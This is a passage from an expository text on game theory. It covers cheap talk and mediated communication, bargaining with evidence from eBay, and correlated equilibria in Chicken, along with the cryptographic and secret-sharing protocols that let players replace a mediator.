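These figures depend on the engineer wanting the same extra amount for every project. *The art of brevity* (Alonso and Rantakari, 2022) identifies a class of conflicts in which a single message does as well as any mediator. In the simplest cases, the bias grows steadily with the state and is zero at one end of the range.

Suppose the engineer wants 20% more than each project costs. On average she still wants \$100,000 too much, but she and the manager now agree about projects that cost nothing. A single message can then place a project's cost in one of infinitely many intervals. The top one runs from about \$420,000 to \$1 million, and each of the others is about 42% as long as the one above it. The manager's expected loss is 0.0175, and neither further talk nor a mediator can reduce it. If her bias were a fixed \$100,000, his expected loss would be at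 least 0.0300.

Arieli and colleagues prove that when the receiver has only two actions, a mediator cannot raise the best payoff that either player can get from long talk. Suppose the receiver can accept or reject a proposal. Every sender type that wants acceptance will send the report most likely to get it, so all these types have the same chance of acceptance. The types that want rejection likewise share a single, lower chance of acceptance. If the receiver is willing to follow advice that differs between the two groups, he must do at least as well by accepting the first group and rejecting the second. The sender can therefore say which action she wants, and neither player does worse than with the mediator.

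A mediator may still help an outsider who cares about the decision, and Arieli and colleagues show that this benefit can be arbitrarily large relative to what talk achieves. They also give a three-action game in which a mediator makes both sender and receiver better off than any conversation could.

Corrao and Dai (2026), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, study senders who want the same thing whatever the facts are, such as a seller who wants as many sales as possible. Their example has three buyers, two general users and one specialist. The product costs 1/3 and is worth 1 to the buyers it suits and 0 to the others, so each buyer purchases it if the chance that it suits them is at least 1/3.

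Suppose the product suits the specialist with probability 1/5 and the general users otherwise. With no further information, only the two general users buy. The seller wants all three to think the product might suit them and would say whatever achieved this, so they have no reason to believe the seller, and sales stay at 2. More rounds would not help, because a seller with such preferences can get no more from a long conversation than from a single message.

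A platform that cannot check the product can do better by committing to the following rule for announcements.

| Seller's report | Platform's announcement | Probability | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits general users | "General" | 2/3 | 2 |
| Suits general users | "Could be either" | 1/3 | 3 |
| Suits the specialist | "Could be either" | 2/3 | 3 |
| Suits the specialist | "Specialist" | 1/3 | 1 |

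After "could be either", the probability that the product suits the specialist is exactly 1/3, so all three buy. The seller expects $7/3$ sales from either report, so has no reason to lie. Without the occasional "specialist" announcement, which loses the seller two sales, the seller would always report that the product suits the specialist.

If the platform could verify the product, it would not need that announcement and could raise expected sales to $13/5$. Corrao and Dai prove that for senders of this kind, a mediator who cannot verify reports achieves as much as one who can only when talk alone would too. They also show when such a mediator improves on talk. There must be a belief near the buyers' initial one that the seller prefers to the outcome of talk, and a second belief, further away in the same direction, that the seller likes less than that outcome. The mediator uses the second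 belief to make the first credible. Here the two beliefs are probabilities of 1/3 and 1 that the product suits the specialist.

Both results assume that the mediator's rule is already in place when the sender reports. Koessler and Skreta (2026), in *Informed communication equilibrium*, instead let the informed player choose the mediator after learning the facts, so the choice itself might reveal something. They prove that a mediated outcome can still occur in equilibrium if, for some belief the others might hold about the informed player, each type gets at least as much as it would without communication. The rule that is best on average fails this test in one of their examples with several receivers.

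The optimal mediator for the engineer with $b=1/3$ passes the same test. If she proposed a different mediator, the manager could conclude that her project costs nothing, ignore all further messages and set a budget of zero. Every engineer would be worse off with that budget than with the optimal mediator.

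## The seller and the buyer: talk before bargaining

When a buyer and a seller bargain, both have private information and both must agree to the deal, unlike the engineer and the manager, where one knows the facts and the other decides. The buyer knows the most he would pay, and the seller knows the least she would accept. The seller will ask for more if the buyer seems eager, so it is not obvious why he would ever admit that he is.

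In *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989), a buyer and a seller each say whether they are keen before submitting bids. Admitting to being keen worsens the price but makes bargaining more likely to go ahead. A buyer who values the good highly has a lot to lose if it doesn't, so he admits he is keen and accepts the worse price. One who values it less would rather risk bargaining not going ahead.

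### Who says "keen"

Suppose a buyer's value for a second-hand guitar and the seller's cost of parting with it are independent, and each is equally likely to be any amount between \$0 and \$100. The buyer and seller name prices simultaneously. If the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

In one equilibrium with talk, the buyer says "keen" if his value is at least about \$78, and the seller says it if her cost is at most about \$22. Their bids then depend on what both have said:

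- If both are keen, both name \$50 and they trade.
- If only the buyer is keen, he bids \$13.90 plus two-thirds of his value. She asks \$26.86 plus two-thirds of her cost, or \$65.72 if that is higher. No keen buyer bids less than \$65.72, so she has no reason to ask for less.
- If only the seller is keen, the bids are the mirror image, and prices are as far below \$50 as they would otherwise be above it.
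- If neither is keen, he bids \$0, she asks \$100, and there is no trade.

To find the cut-off, let $y$ be the value, in hundreds of dollars, at which the buyer is indifferent between the two statements. The seller is then keen with probability $1-y$, and

$$(1-y)\left(y-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac13\left(\tfrac{7y}{4}-1\right)^2=(1-y)\left(\tfrac{5y}{4}-\tfrac12\right).$$

The left-hand side is the buyer's expected gain from saying "keen". Its first term comes from keen sellers, who charge him \$50, and its second from reluctant sellers, who charge more. If he says "not keen", he trades only with keen sellers, but at an average price of about \$31. The solution is $y\approx0.777$.

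| Buyer's value | Chance of trade if "keen" | Expected gain if "keen" | Chance of trade if "not keen" | Expected gain if "not keen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$60 | 22% | \$2.23 | 22% | \$6.55 |
| \$77.73 | 58% | \$10.50 | 22% | \$10.50 |
| \$90 | 71% | \$18.41 | 22% | \$13.23 |

If a buyer with a value of \$60 admits he is keen, he only raises the price he faces, because reluctant sellers want more than he would pay. A buyer with a value of \$90 more than triples his chance of a trade by admitting it.

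Bidding without talk could not produce this outcome. In the equilibrium with talk, buyers with values of \$80 and \$90 both pay a keen seller exactly \$50, but they pay \$66.48 and \$69.81 respectively to a seller with a cost of \$40. Without talk, each buyer would have to submit the same bid whichever seller he faced. Since the price is the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's bids, the two buyers could pay a keen seller the same price only by bidding the same amount, and then their prices would also match when they faced the seller with a cost of \$40. Talk lets a buyer bid one way against a keen seller and another way against a reluctant one.

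The equilibrium depends on the buyer and seller walking away when both say "not keen". A buyer with a value of \$70 and a seller with a cost of \$30 both say this and lose a trade worth \$40. They would both like to start again, so the equilibrium is not renegotiation-proof. If everyone expected a second chance, a keen buyer would risk less by sounding reluctant.

### When the seller simply names a price

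Talk can lose its effect if only one side sets the price. In *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) let a buyer and a seller exchange messages for any fixed number of rounds. The seller then posts a price, which the buyer accepts or rejects. They prove that with a single good, talk helps neither side, because every equilibrium has a counterpart in which the messages carry no information and each type of buyer and seller has the same expected payoff.

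In one of their examples, the buyer's value is \$100 with probability 5%, \$50 with probability 30% and \$10 otherwise. The seller's cost is \$0 with probability 60% and \$40 otherwise. Without talk, she charges \$50 whatever her cost. Suppose the buyer promises to say "B" if his value is \$50 and "A" if it is \$100 or \$10. If he kept his promise, she would charge \$50 after "B". After "A", she would charge \$10 if her cost was \$0 and \$100 if it was \$40. Her expected profit would rise from \$11.90 to \$15.60, and his expected gain from \$2.50 to \$2.70. But a buyer with a value of \$50 gains nothing by saying "B" and would gain \$24 on average by saying "A", so she cannot rely on the promise.

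This buyer risks nothing by lying, whereas a keen guitar buyer who pretends to be reluctant may lose the trade.

Talk can help again when there is more than one thing to discuss. In another example from Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, a dealer has one car, either red or blue, and the buyer states his favourite colour before learning the car's colour. Half the buyers are "sticklers", who would pay \$40 for a car in their favourite colour and nothing for one in the other. The rest are "enthusiasts", who would pay \$48 for their favourite and \$46 for the other. The car costs the dealer \$30.

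Without talk, the dealer charges \$46 and sells only to enthusiasts. If the buyer names the colour the dealer has, she does better to charge \$40 and sell to both kinds of buyer. Her expected profit rises from \$8 to \$9, and the buyer's expected gain rises from \$0.50 to \$2. But an enthusiast expects to gain \$4 whether he names his real favourite or the other colour, so a small change in the numbers could give him a reason to lie.

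### Round numbers on eBay

Sellers on eBay can invite offers below their asking price. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) used millions of these negotiations to test whether sellers reveal a weak bargaining position by asking for a round number. Items listed at multiples of \$100 received offers 8% to 12% lower, but they were 15% to 25% more likely to sell.

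Their 2016 draft describes data on 10.5 million listings of collectibles priced between \$50 and \$550. Round-number listings received their first offer 6 to 11 days sooner, and the average wait was 28 days. An asking price affects the payoffs, so it is not cheap talk in the strict sense. But a seller who wants about \$100 can ask for either \$100 or \$100.24, and Backus and colleagues treat that kind of choice as the message.

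The lower offers and quicker sales show the same kind of trade-off as in Farrell and Gibbons's model. If round numbers only lowered the price, no informed seller would use them. For round numbers to be a signal, the sellers who use them must also differ from the others, and buyers must know it. Sellers with round asking prices were in fact more likely than others to accept an offer that was the same fraction of the asking price. When they made a counter-offer instead, it was usually lower relative to their asking price than other sellers' counter-offers were.

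Buyers' beliefs are harder to observe. Backus and colleagues looked at what buyers clicked on when they could see only a title, a small picture and a price. Round-number listings did not appear in more searches, but they received about 0.7 to 1.6 more views a day, compared with an average of two for all listings. Among items that sold, those listed at \$100, \$200 or \$300 were also less likely to sell at the full asking price, as if buyers expected a discount, but there was no clear difference at \$400 and \$500. Backus and Tadelis (2020) call the evidence on beliefs "less direct" than the rest in a later summary, *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*.

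### Careless sellers and poorer goods

Sellers might instead choose round prices without thinking, and buyers might be taking advantage. Backus and colleagues reply that sellers who don't know what an item is worth should wait to see what people offer, but sellers who use round prices accept low offers quickly. Experienced sellers use round prices too. In the draft's comparison of listings by the same seller, a price of \$100 reduces first offers by \$5.41 among the most experienced tenth of sellers and by a statistically insignificant \$1.39 among the least experienced tenth.

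That pattern is hard to explain by carelessness, but some novices may well choose round numbers without meaning anything by them. Of their listings priced between \$85 and \$115, the least experienced sellers put 16% at exactly \$100, and the most experienced only 5%.

Goods listed at round prices might also be worse. A seller with a chipped vase may be more inclined to round the price, and buyers can see the chip in the photograph even if the data don't record it. Backus and colleagues addressed this by using British listings that also appeared on the American site. An item priced at £100 appears to Americans with the same photograph but a dollar price that isn't round. If buyers were reacting only to the item's condition, Americans and Britons should reduce their offers equally.

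British and American buyers both offered less for items with round prices in pounds, but British buyers reduced their offers more, by about an extra £2 at £100 and £15 to £19 at £500. This is good evidence that the round number itself has an effect. Because the effect is smaller than in the main comparison and Americans also offered less, part of the original gap may reflect poorer goods. But the test may also understate the effect, since Americans could see the price in pounds once they clicked on an item.

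In the draft's estimates, comparing each seller's round-price listings with the same seller's other listings cuts the gap in first offers from \$4.84 to \$1.19 at \$100, but only from \$31 to \$24 at \$500. If impatient people tend to be impatient about everything they sell, this comparison removes some of the signal along with the differences in quality.

We cannot tell from the data why a seller is in a weak position. She might be impatient, dislike haggling or have no other buyer in prospect. Backus and colleagues tried to calculate how impatient a seller would have to be to find a round price worthwhile, but their answers ranged from arbitrarily large negative values to arbitrarily large positive ones, depending on what they assumed about her costs and alternatives. The British test also covers only the offers, so we have only the ordinary comparisons to judge whether a round number causes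 quicker sales or goes with items that would have sold quickly anyway.

The eBay data also cannot show that anyone reasons about signals. Backus and colleagues think people may be following a habit or social norm that has survived because nobody gains by departing from it. In Illinois, homes listed at round prices sold for about \$600 less than similar homes listed by the same agents, which suggests that the habit is not limited to eBay. The housing data contain no unsold homes or waiting times, so they cannot show whether those sellers were more likely to sell or sold faster in return.

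### More trade than self-interest allows

A self-interested buyer and seller may each know only their own valuation and be unsure whether a trade is worthwhile. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that in this case, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can get them to make every worthwhile trade, whatever form of talk it includes.

In the guitar example, making every worthwhile trade would produce an average combined gain of \$16.67, including the occasions when no trade is worthwhile. The bound is \$14.06. The buyer and seller can reach it without talking, in an equilibrium where they trade whenever his value exceeds her cost by at least \$25. The equilibrium with "keen" and "not keen" produces only \$12.98. Talk changes who trades, giving buyers with values between about \$19 and \$25 a chance to trade that they would not otherwise have, but it reduces the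 combined gain.

*How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) studied this kind of bargaining in the laboratory, with private valuations on both sides. Players who could talk first realised more of the possible gains than any equilibrium allows, especially when they talked face to face. They did this by settling on a single price that reflected both valuations, and then both bidding that price.

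Suppose the guitar is worth \$60 to the buyer and \$40 to the seller. In the best equilibrium without talk, they don't trade, because the gap is only \$20. If both state their true valuations and split the difference, they trade at \$50. A selfish buyer would instead claim that the guitar was worth only \$45 to him, and if the seller believed him, he would pay \$42.50. If enough people tell the truth anyway, and their partners count on it, more trades go through than the bound permits.

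Farrell and Rabin read the result as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. That would fit with the senders who revealed too much about the state in advice experiments and the dictators who kept their promises in Jena. But a group can also beat the bound if some of its members are honest only because they fail to see what they could gain by lying, so we can't tell from the gains alone whether people were honest on principle or by mistake.

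A change at eBay's German site provides a test outside the laboratory. In late May 2016 the site began to let desktop users attach a message to an offer, while mobile app users still could not. Backus, Blake and colleagues, in *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*, used this difference to estimate the effect of the messages. According to Backus and Tadelis, negotiations were 7% more likely to succeed for people who chose to send a message.

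The effect took four weeks to build up. Most buyers used the system once, but sellers came back and changed what they wrote, and their messages grew more alike. Experienced sellers were polite without being effusive, and they warned buyers about charges such as money-transfer fees. Both sides want the buyer to know about such charges, so the German result does not depend on anyone being honest against their own interest.

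## Chicken: why two players cannot replace a mediator by talking

Unlike a buyer and a seller, the players in Chicken have no private information before they talk, but both would gain if each could learn something that the other did not. Two drivers, Alice and Bob, head towards each other on a narrow road, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

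| | Bob: swerve | Bob: straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Alice: straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The drivers earn most in total when both swerve. But this is not a Nash equilibrium, because either of them could get 7 instead of 6 by going straight.

### What a mediator adds

There are two Nash equilibria without randomising, and in each of them one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, both randomise. If Bob swerves with probability $s$, Alice expects

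$$\text{swerve: } 6s+2(1-s)=2+4s, \qquad \text{straight: } 7s.$$

These are equal at $s=2/3$, where each is worth 14/3, or about 4.67. Bob's calculation is the same, so the drivers crash with probability 1/9.

Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately advises each driver what to do. If Alice's advice is "straight", she knows that Bob's is "swerve", so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If her advice is "swerve", Bob's is equally likely to be either action, so she gets $(6+2)/2=4$ on average by obeying and $7/2=3.5$ by going straight. Both drivers therefore obey, and each expects $(6+2+7)/3=5$.

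The mediator can do slightly better by making both drivers swerve more often. Let $p$ be the probability of that outcome and $r$ the probability of each of the other two. A driver whose advice is "swerve" obeys if

$$6p+2r\ge 7p, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p\le 2r.$$

Since $p+2r=1$, the largest possible $p$ is 1/2, with $r=1/4$. Each driver then expects $6\cdot\tfrac12+(2+7)\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac{21}{4}$, or 5.25. A driver told to swerve expects 14/3 from either action, and so is just willing to obey. A driver told to go straight gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. Sending both drivers straight some of the time would only lower their payoffs, so 21/4 is the highest equal payoff that any correlated equilibrium can give them.

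### Why plain talk cannot match it

Suppose Alice and Bob have finished talking, and let $h$ be the complete list of their messages. Both may have tossed private coins along the way, but each message depended only on the sender's own coins and on earlier messages, which both drivers had seen. So once Bob knows $h$, he can learn nothing more about Alice's coins from his own, and the same is true for Alice. Their actions are therefore independent given $h$.

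In an equilibrium of the cheap-talk extension, every action that Alice might take after $h$ must be a best response to what she expects from Bob, and his must be a best response to what he expects from her. Since both base their expectations on the same $h$, their play after it is a Nash equilibrium of Chicken. Different conversations can lead to different equilibria, so their expected payoffs are

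$$\sum_h \Pr(h)\,\big(u_A(\sigma^h),\,u_B(\sigma^h)\big),$$

where $\sigma^h$ is the Nash equilibrium they play after $h$. This is an average of Nash payoffs. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, credit the bound to Imre Bárány. It applies to every two-player game without private information.

In Chicken, the drivers' payoffs add up to 9 in each pure equilibrium, where one goes straight and the other swerves, and to 28/3 in the mixed equilibrium. Talk can only average these equilibria, so the most it can give the drivers in an equal split is 14/3 each, which they can get without talking by playing the mixed equilibrium. A jointly controlled lottery helped Pat and Chris, but here a fair lottery between the two pure equilibria would give each driver only 4.5.

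### The missing ingredient is privacy

Authentication and integrity are not enough for Alice and Bob to replace the mediator, because each driver needs to learn their own advice without learning the other's. Suppose Alice draws a pair of actions and sends Bob his as advice. He knows that the message is from her and unaltered, but she has seen both actions, and whenever both are "swerve", she prefers to go straight. If they draw the pair together, both see both actions, and both face the same temptation. Signing the messages would not help, since there is no third party to convince.

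Larger groups can avoid the problem by sending some messages that not everyone can read. For two players, *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk* (Vida and Forges, 2011) lists remedies including urns or envelopes, cryptography, and private signals that the players receive before they talk.

Imperfect understanding can also provide privacy. In an example from *Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025), a physician and a lawyer hold a lottery using words from their own professions. Each understands the other's words with probability 2/3, and neither knows whether the other has understood. The paper's payoffs differ slightly from the ones here, but the example works with these too.

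The lottery assigns one driver to go straight and the other to swerve. Drivers follow their assignments if they understand the lottery and swerve if they don't.

- If Alice does not understand, she expects Bob to go straight with probability 1/3. Both actions are then worth 14/3 to her, so she may as well swerve.
- If she understands that she should go straight, she knows that Bob will swerve whether or not he has understood.
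- If she understands that she should swerve, she expects Bob to go straight with probability 2/3. Swerving gives her 10/3 and going straight 7/3.

The three outcomes without a crash are equally likely, and each driver's expected payoff is 5. The proof above does not apply because the drivers no longer know the same things about their conversation. Blume shows that more elaborate arrangements of this kind can produce every correlated equilibrium of Chicken.

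### Advice in code

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin use encryption to get the privacy they need. They assume that the players have too little computing power to break a good cipher. Alice has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a secret key, which only she can use to decrypt one. The encryption is randomised, so two encryptions of "swerve" look unrelated.

The cipher must also let people change a hidden message without reading it. If 0 stands for "swerve" and 1 for "straight", Bob can turn an encrypted action into a fresh encryption of the same action or of the opposite one. The protocol then has four steps:

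1. Alice writes down the three pairs of actions without a crash, shuffles them, encrypts each of the six actions separately and sends Bob the encrypted list.
2. Bob picks a pair at random. He re-encrypts Alice's action so that she cannot recognise which pair it came from. He also tosses a coin to decide whether to flip his own hidden action, a step called blinding, and sends her both results.
3. Alice decrypts her action, which is her advice. She also decrypts Bob's, but she cannot tell whether he has flipped it, so it tells her nothing. She sends him the decrypted result.
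4. Bob reverses the flip if he made one, and has his advice.

For example, suppose Bob picks the pair in which both drivers swerve, and flips his action. Alice decrypts "swerve" for herself and "straight" for him. She sends him "straight", and he flips it back to "swerve". Alice knows the order of the list but not which pair Bob picked, and Bob knows the position but not which pair was there. Each thinks the other's advice is equally likely to be either action, as it would be with the mediator. To reach 21/4 instead of 5, they put the pair with two swerves on the list twice.

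Bob's advice is better hidden than Alice's. His coin toss hides it completely, so Alice could not discover it even with unlimited computing power. Only the cipher hides her advice from Bob. If he could break it and saw that both players had been advised to swerve, he would go straight. The bound on plain talk therefore fails here only because Bob cannot work out everything the messages reveal.

Either player might also cheat. Alice could fill the list with pairs in which she goes straight and Bob swerves. Bob could encrypt "swerve" himself and send it to Alice in place of an action from the list. Dodis and colleagues prevent this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show the other player that a step was done correctly and reveal nothing else. A streamlined version of the whole protocol takes five messages.

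The result is a computational Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a negligible amount through any computationally feasible deviation. This limit cannot be zero, because Bob might guess Alice's secret key.

In *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen (2013) study a version of Chicken with payoffs of 15, 6, 21 and 0 in place of 6, 2, 7 and 0, in which a mediator can get each player 14 on average. They prove that any protocol achieving this without the mediator could be turned into one for oblivious transfer, a basic building block of cryptography, so simpler methods would not be enough. In their form of oblivious transfer, one player holds a random bit, the other receives it half the time, and the first cannot tell whether it arrived.

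### Punishing a player who quits

Alice learns her advice before Bob learns his. If she is told to swerve, she might break off the protocol and hope for something better. Cryptography cannot force her to continue, so Dodis and colleagues add a punishment. If Alice quits or Bob catches her cheating, he holds her to her minmax payoff, the lowest he can force on her. In Chicken he does this by going straight, which leaves her at most 2, whereas continuing is worth 4 to her even when she is told to swerve.

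In every two-player game without private information, the punishment is severe enough that a player never gains by quitting and accepting it. This is because following the mediator's advice is a best response to some mixture of the other player's actions, and a best response to any mixture gives at least the minmax payoff.

But the other player may not want to carry out the punishment. In Chicken, Bob would do so willingly, because his favourite equilibrium is the one where he goes straight and Alice swerves. In other games, punishing a quitter may hurt both players, which makes the threat empty. Hubáček and colleagues prove that encrypted talk can reach a correlated equilibrium without empty threats exactly when every piece of advice is worth at least as much to its recipient as the recipient's worst Nash equilibrium. Chicken passes this test, because each driver's worst Nash equilibrium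 is worth 2. They also construct a game that fails the test for every number of actions per player from four upwards. In each of these games, both players would prefer the correlated equilibrium to the only Nash equilibrium.

In those games, a player with bad advice can undermine the protocol by following it to the end and then showing the other player everything she has seen. The advice is no longer private, so the bound on plain talk applies again. Their play is then an average of Nash equilibria, which gives her at least her payoff in the worst one for her. Revealing the advice to both players gradually does not prevent this, because she can wait until both have received all of it.

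### How long two players must talk

Five messages are enough in Chicken, but two players with private information may need far more. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern's *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) shows this with a game about a secret number from 0 to 6. Each player has one of the two pieces of information needed to work out the number, and each must then name a number. In one version, both get 1 if both are right or both are wrong. If only one is right, that player gets 2 and the other gets 0. A mediator could collect the two pieces and tell both players the number at the same moment.

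In a conversation, one player can get ahead of the other. Suppose the talk lasts $b$ rounds on average and ends with both players knowing the number. At least half the time it ends within $2b$ rounds. Each player starts with a 1/7 chance of guessing correctly, so after $2b$ rounds the chance is at least

$$\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac17=\tfrac47.$$

The first player's chance has then risen by at least 3/7 in $2b$ rounds, so in some round it rises by at least $3/(14b)$. The second player's chance just before that round is therefore either at least $3/(28b)$ above the first player's chance before the round or at least $3/(28b)$ below her chance after it. In the first case, the second player can gain at least $3/(28b)$ by falling silent before the round. In the second, the first player can gain as much by hearing the second player's message and sending none herself. To hold this gain below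 0.001, the players must talk for more than 100 rounds on average.

In that version of the game, neither player can punish a quitter. With different payoffs they can, but then the length of the talk must depend on how much a player gains by being the only one to know the number. For any average length, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern find payoffs that make quitting worthwhile. Both limits hold even if the players can use cryptography.

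Amparo Urbano and Jose Vila published two-player protocols in 2002 and 2004 whose length does not depend on the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues conclude that these protocols cannot be correct in general. Teague also criticised the approach in *Problems With Coordination in Two-Player Games* (2008), which Hubáček and colleagues cite as having shown that it was flawed. Even so, Vida and Forges list Urbano and Vila's work alongside that of Dodis and colleagues as a solution for two players, as does Blume.

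According to Abraham and colleagues, Dodis and colleagues' protocol does not have this problem. It is designed for games without private information, where if Alice quits, she has learned only which move she was supposed to play. Knowing that is of little use to her once Bob stops following his own advice and punishes her. By contrast, a player who has learned a secret number still knows it after the other player stops cooperating.

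### Deposits and public advice

A smart contract can also replace the mediator. It is a program on a blockchain whose code everyone can inspect and which can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* (Barakbayeva, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses one to give each player private advice, with either oblivious transfer or zero-knowledge proofs to keep the two players' advice separate. This reproduces the mediator's role, so the best equal split in Chicken is still 21/4.

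*On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (Hubáček and Yeo, 2026) gives up privacy and relies on deposits instead. Alice and Bob each pay a deposit into a smart contract, which then shows both players the full pair of recommended actions. They play Chicken, which the contract cannot observe, and then simultaneously report whether the other followed the advice. If Bob reports that Alice disobeyed, the contract destroys her deposit. Otherwise she gets it back. Bob's deposit depends on Alice's report in the same way.

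The contract can advise both drivers to swerve every time. Hubáček and Yeo use a deposit of 10 in their example, but their formula requires only 2. If both drivers report honestly, a deposit of 2 changes their payoffs as follows.

| | Bob: swerve | Bob: straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| Alice: straight | 5, 2 | −2, −2 |

Swerving is now better for each driver whatever the other does, and both get 6. No mediator could achieve this in the original game, because a driver who knew that the other would swerve would go straight. The contract achieves it because the messages are no longer cheap talk. Each driver has put up money in advance, and Alice loses 2 if the message "Alice went straight" is sent. The advice can be public because neither driver gains by disobeying it.

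The scheme still depends on the players' reports. Bob's report affects only Alice's deposit, so he has no financial reason either to be honest or to lie. Honest reporting is therefore part of an equilibrium, but in other equilibria both drivers always vouch for each other and play Chicken as if there were no deposits. The players could also agree to ignore the advice and vouch for each other if another pair of actions suited them better. To prevent this, Hubáček and Yeo allow only advice that cannot be changed to benefit one player without hurting the other.

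Control over someone else's deposit also makes extortion possible. Alice could threaten to report Bob falsely unless he pays her. By itself the threat is weak, because she could take his money and report him anyway. But she could set up a second contract that would make her lose a larger sum if she broke her side of the bargain. Hubáček and Yeo find that their scheme is safe from such threats if the advice always gives both players the same payoff, as it does when both drivers swerve, and unsafe otherwise. They assume that the players meet only once, start with no money beyond their deposits, cannot hide their identities and can take an extortioner to court.

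## Four or more players: replacing the mediator by conversation

Two spectators are enough to change what Alice and Bob can achieve by talking, even if the spectators are biased. Suppose Carol has bet that Alice will go straight while Bob swerves, and Dave has made the opposite bet. Neither could serve as the mediator, because each would always recommend the outcome they had bet on. But if every pair among the four can talk in private, they can replace the mediator together. They need no encryption, and nobody has to trust any particular one of the others.

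Geffner and Halpern prove that conversation can replace the mediator in every game with four or more players, with or without private information. The players can produce by talking any outcome that a mediator could produce in equilibrium, as long as its probabilities are rational numbers. Talk can never achieve more than a mediator, so the two achieve the same outcomes. If up to $k$ players might cheat together, the number of players $n$ must be greater than $3k$.

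In the example, the four want to carry out the following plan. Both drivers swerve with probability 3/7, and each of them goes straight alone with probability 2/7. A driver whose advice is to swerve expects 4.4 from obeying and 4.2 from going straight, so the plan is a correlated equilibrium. It gives each driver 36/7, or about 5.14, while plain talk between the two could give them at most 14/3 each. (The best plan, worth 5.25, works in the same way, but sevenths keep the arithmetic simple.)

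### Splitting a secret into shares

The players rely on a way of splitting secrets that Adi Shamir published in 1979. They do all their arithmetic modulo 7, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 7, so that $3+6=2$ and $2-6=3$. To split a secret $s$ between 0 and 6, a player picks a second number $c$ from the same range at random and gives player $j$ the share

$$s+cj.$$

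The shares are points on a straight line with slope $c$, and the secret is the line's value at zero. Alice is player 1, Bob 2, Carol 3 and Dave 4. If the secret is 1 and the slope is 3, their shares are 4, 0, 3 and 6.

Alice knows from her share only that $s+c=4$. Each of the seven possible secrets satisfies this equation with exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so she learns nothing about the secret. Any two players can find both the slope and the secret by combining their shares. For example, Alice and Bob can subtract her share from his to get the slope, $0-4=3$, and then subtract the slope from her share to get the secret, $4-3=1$.

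Now suppose the others send Alice their shares so that she can recover the secret, but Dave sends 2 instead of 6. Any two shares determine a line, so Alice can work out the secret each pair implies.

| Pair of shares | Secret |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 1 |
| Alice and Carol | 1 |
| Bob and Carol | 1 |
| Alice and Dave | 0 |
| Bob and Dave | 5 |
| Carol and Dave | 6 |

Three shares are on one line, so Alice uses those and ignores Dave's. A different false share would not have worked better for him. Two different lines cross at most once, so any line through a false share passes through at most one true share.

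With three players, Alice could detect the lie but not correct it. If Bob were absent, her share and Carol's would give 1, while her share and Dave's would give 0, so she would know that Carol or Dave had lied, but not which.

To guard against coalitions of up to $k$ players, the players replace the line with a random polynomial of degree $k$. Any $k$ shares reveal nothing about the secret, and any $k+1$ determine it. The recipient looks for $2k+1$ shares that fit one polynomial of degree $k$. At most $k$ of these are false, so at least $k+1$ are true, and they determine the right polynomial. The recipient can count on $2k+1$ true shares only if the group has at least $3k+1$ members.

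The player who splits the secret could also cheat by handing out numbers that do not lie on a line. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson solved this problem in 1988 with a procedure for verifiable secret sharing, in which the players receive extra numbers that overlap and each pair of players compares the ones that should match.

### Computing with numbers that nobody knows

Suppose the players also hold shares 6, 0, 1 and 2 of a second secret, 5. If each player adds their two shares, the results are 3, 0, 4 and 1. These lie on a line whose value at zero is 6, the sum of the two secrets. The players now hold shares of the sum, and nobody has learned either secret.

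Multiplication takes more work. The products of the players' shares are 3, 0, 3 and 5, which lie on a parabola instead of a line. Its value at zero is 5, the product of the secrets. For any parabola with values $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ at the points 1, 2 and 3, the value at zero is

$$3m_1-3m_2+m_3.$$

The players need to replace the parabola with a line, because multiplying again would give a curve that four points do not determine. Alice, Bob and Carol each split their product into new shares along a fresh random line. Every player then combines the three new shares they receive, using the same formula, and the results lie on a line whose value at zero is the product. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson's protocol includes further checks so that one cheating player cannot spoil this step.

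Addition and multiplication are all the players need, because a polynomial modulo a large enough prime can express any rule with finitely many inputs and outputs. For the two drivers, let $r$ be a random number from 0 to 6, and let 0 mean "swerve" and 1 mean "straight". Modulo 7, the advice is

$$\text{Alice: } 5r^2(r^2-1)(r^2-4), \qquad \text{Bob: } 5r^2(r^2-1)(r^2-2).$$

Both formulas give 0 when $r$ is 0, 1 or 6. Alice's gives 1 only when $r$ is 3 or 4, and Bob's only when $r$ is 2 or 5. These are the odds the players wanted.

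### The conversation, phase by phase

Geffner and Halpern's protocol puts these pieces together:

1. Each player picks a number from 0 to 6 at random and splits it among all four. In a game with private information, the players split their types in the same way. If someone shares nothing, the others use a default value.
2. Each player adds up their shares of the four random numbers, which gives them a share of the total, $r$. The group then computes shares of each driver's advice.
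3. Each player privately sends Alice their share of her advice, and Bob their share of his.
4. Each driver looks for three shares that agree, works out the advice and follows it.

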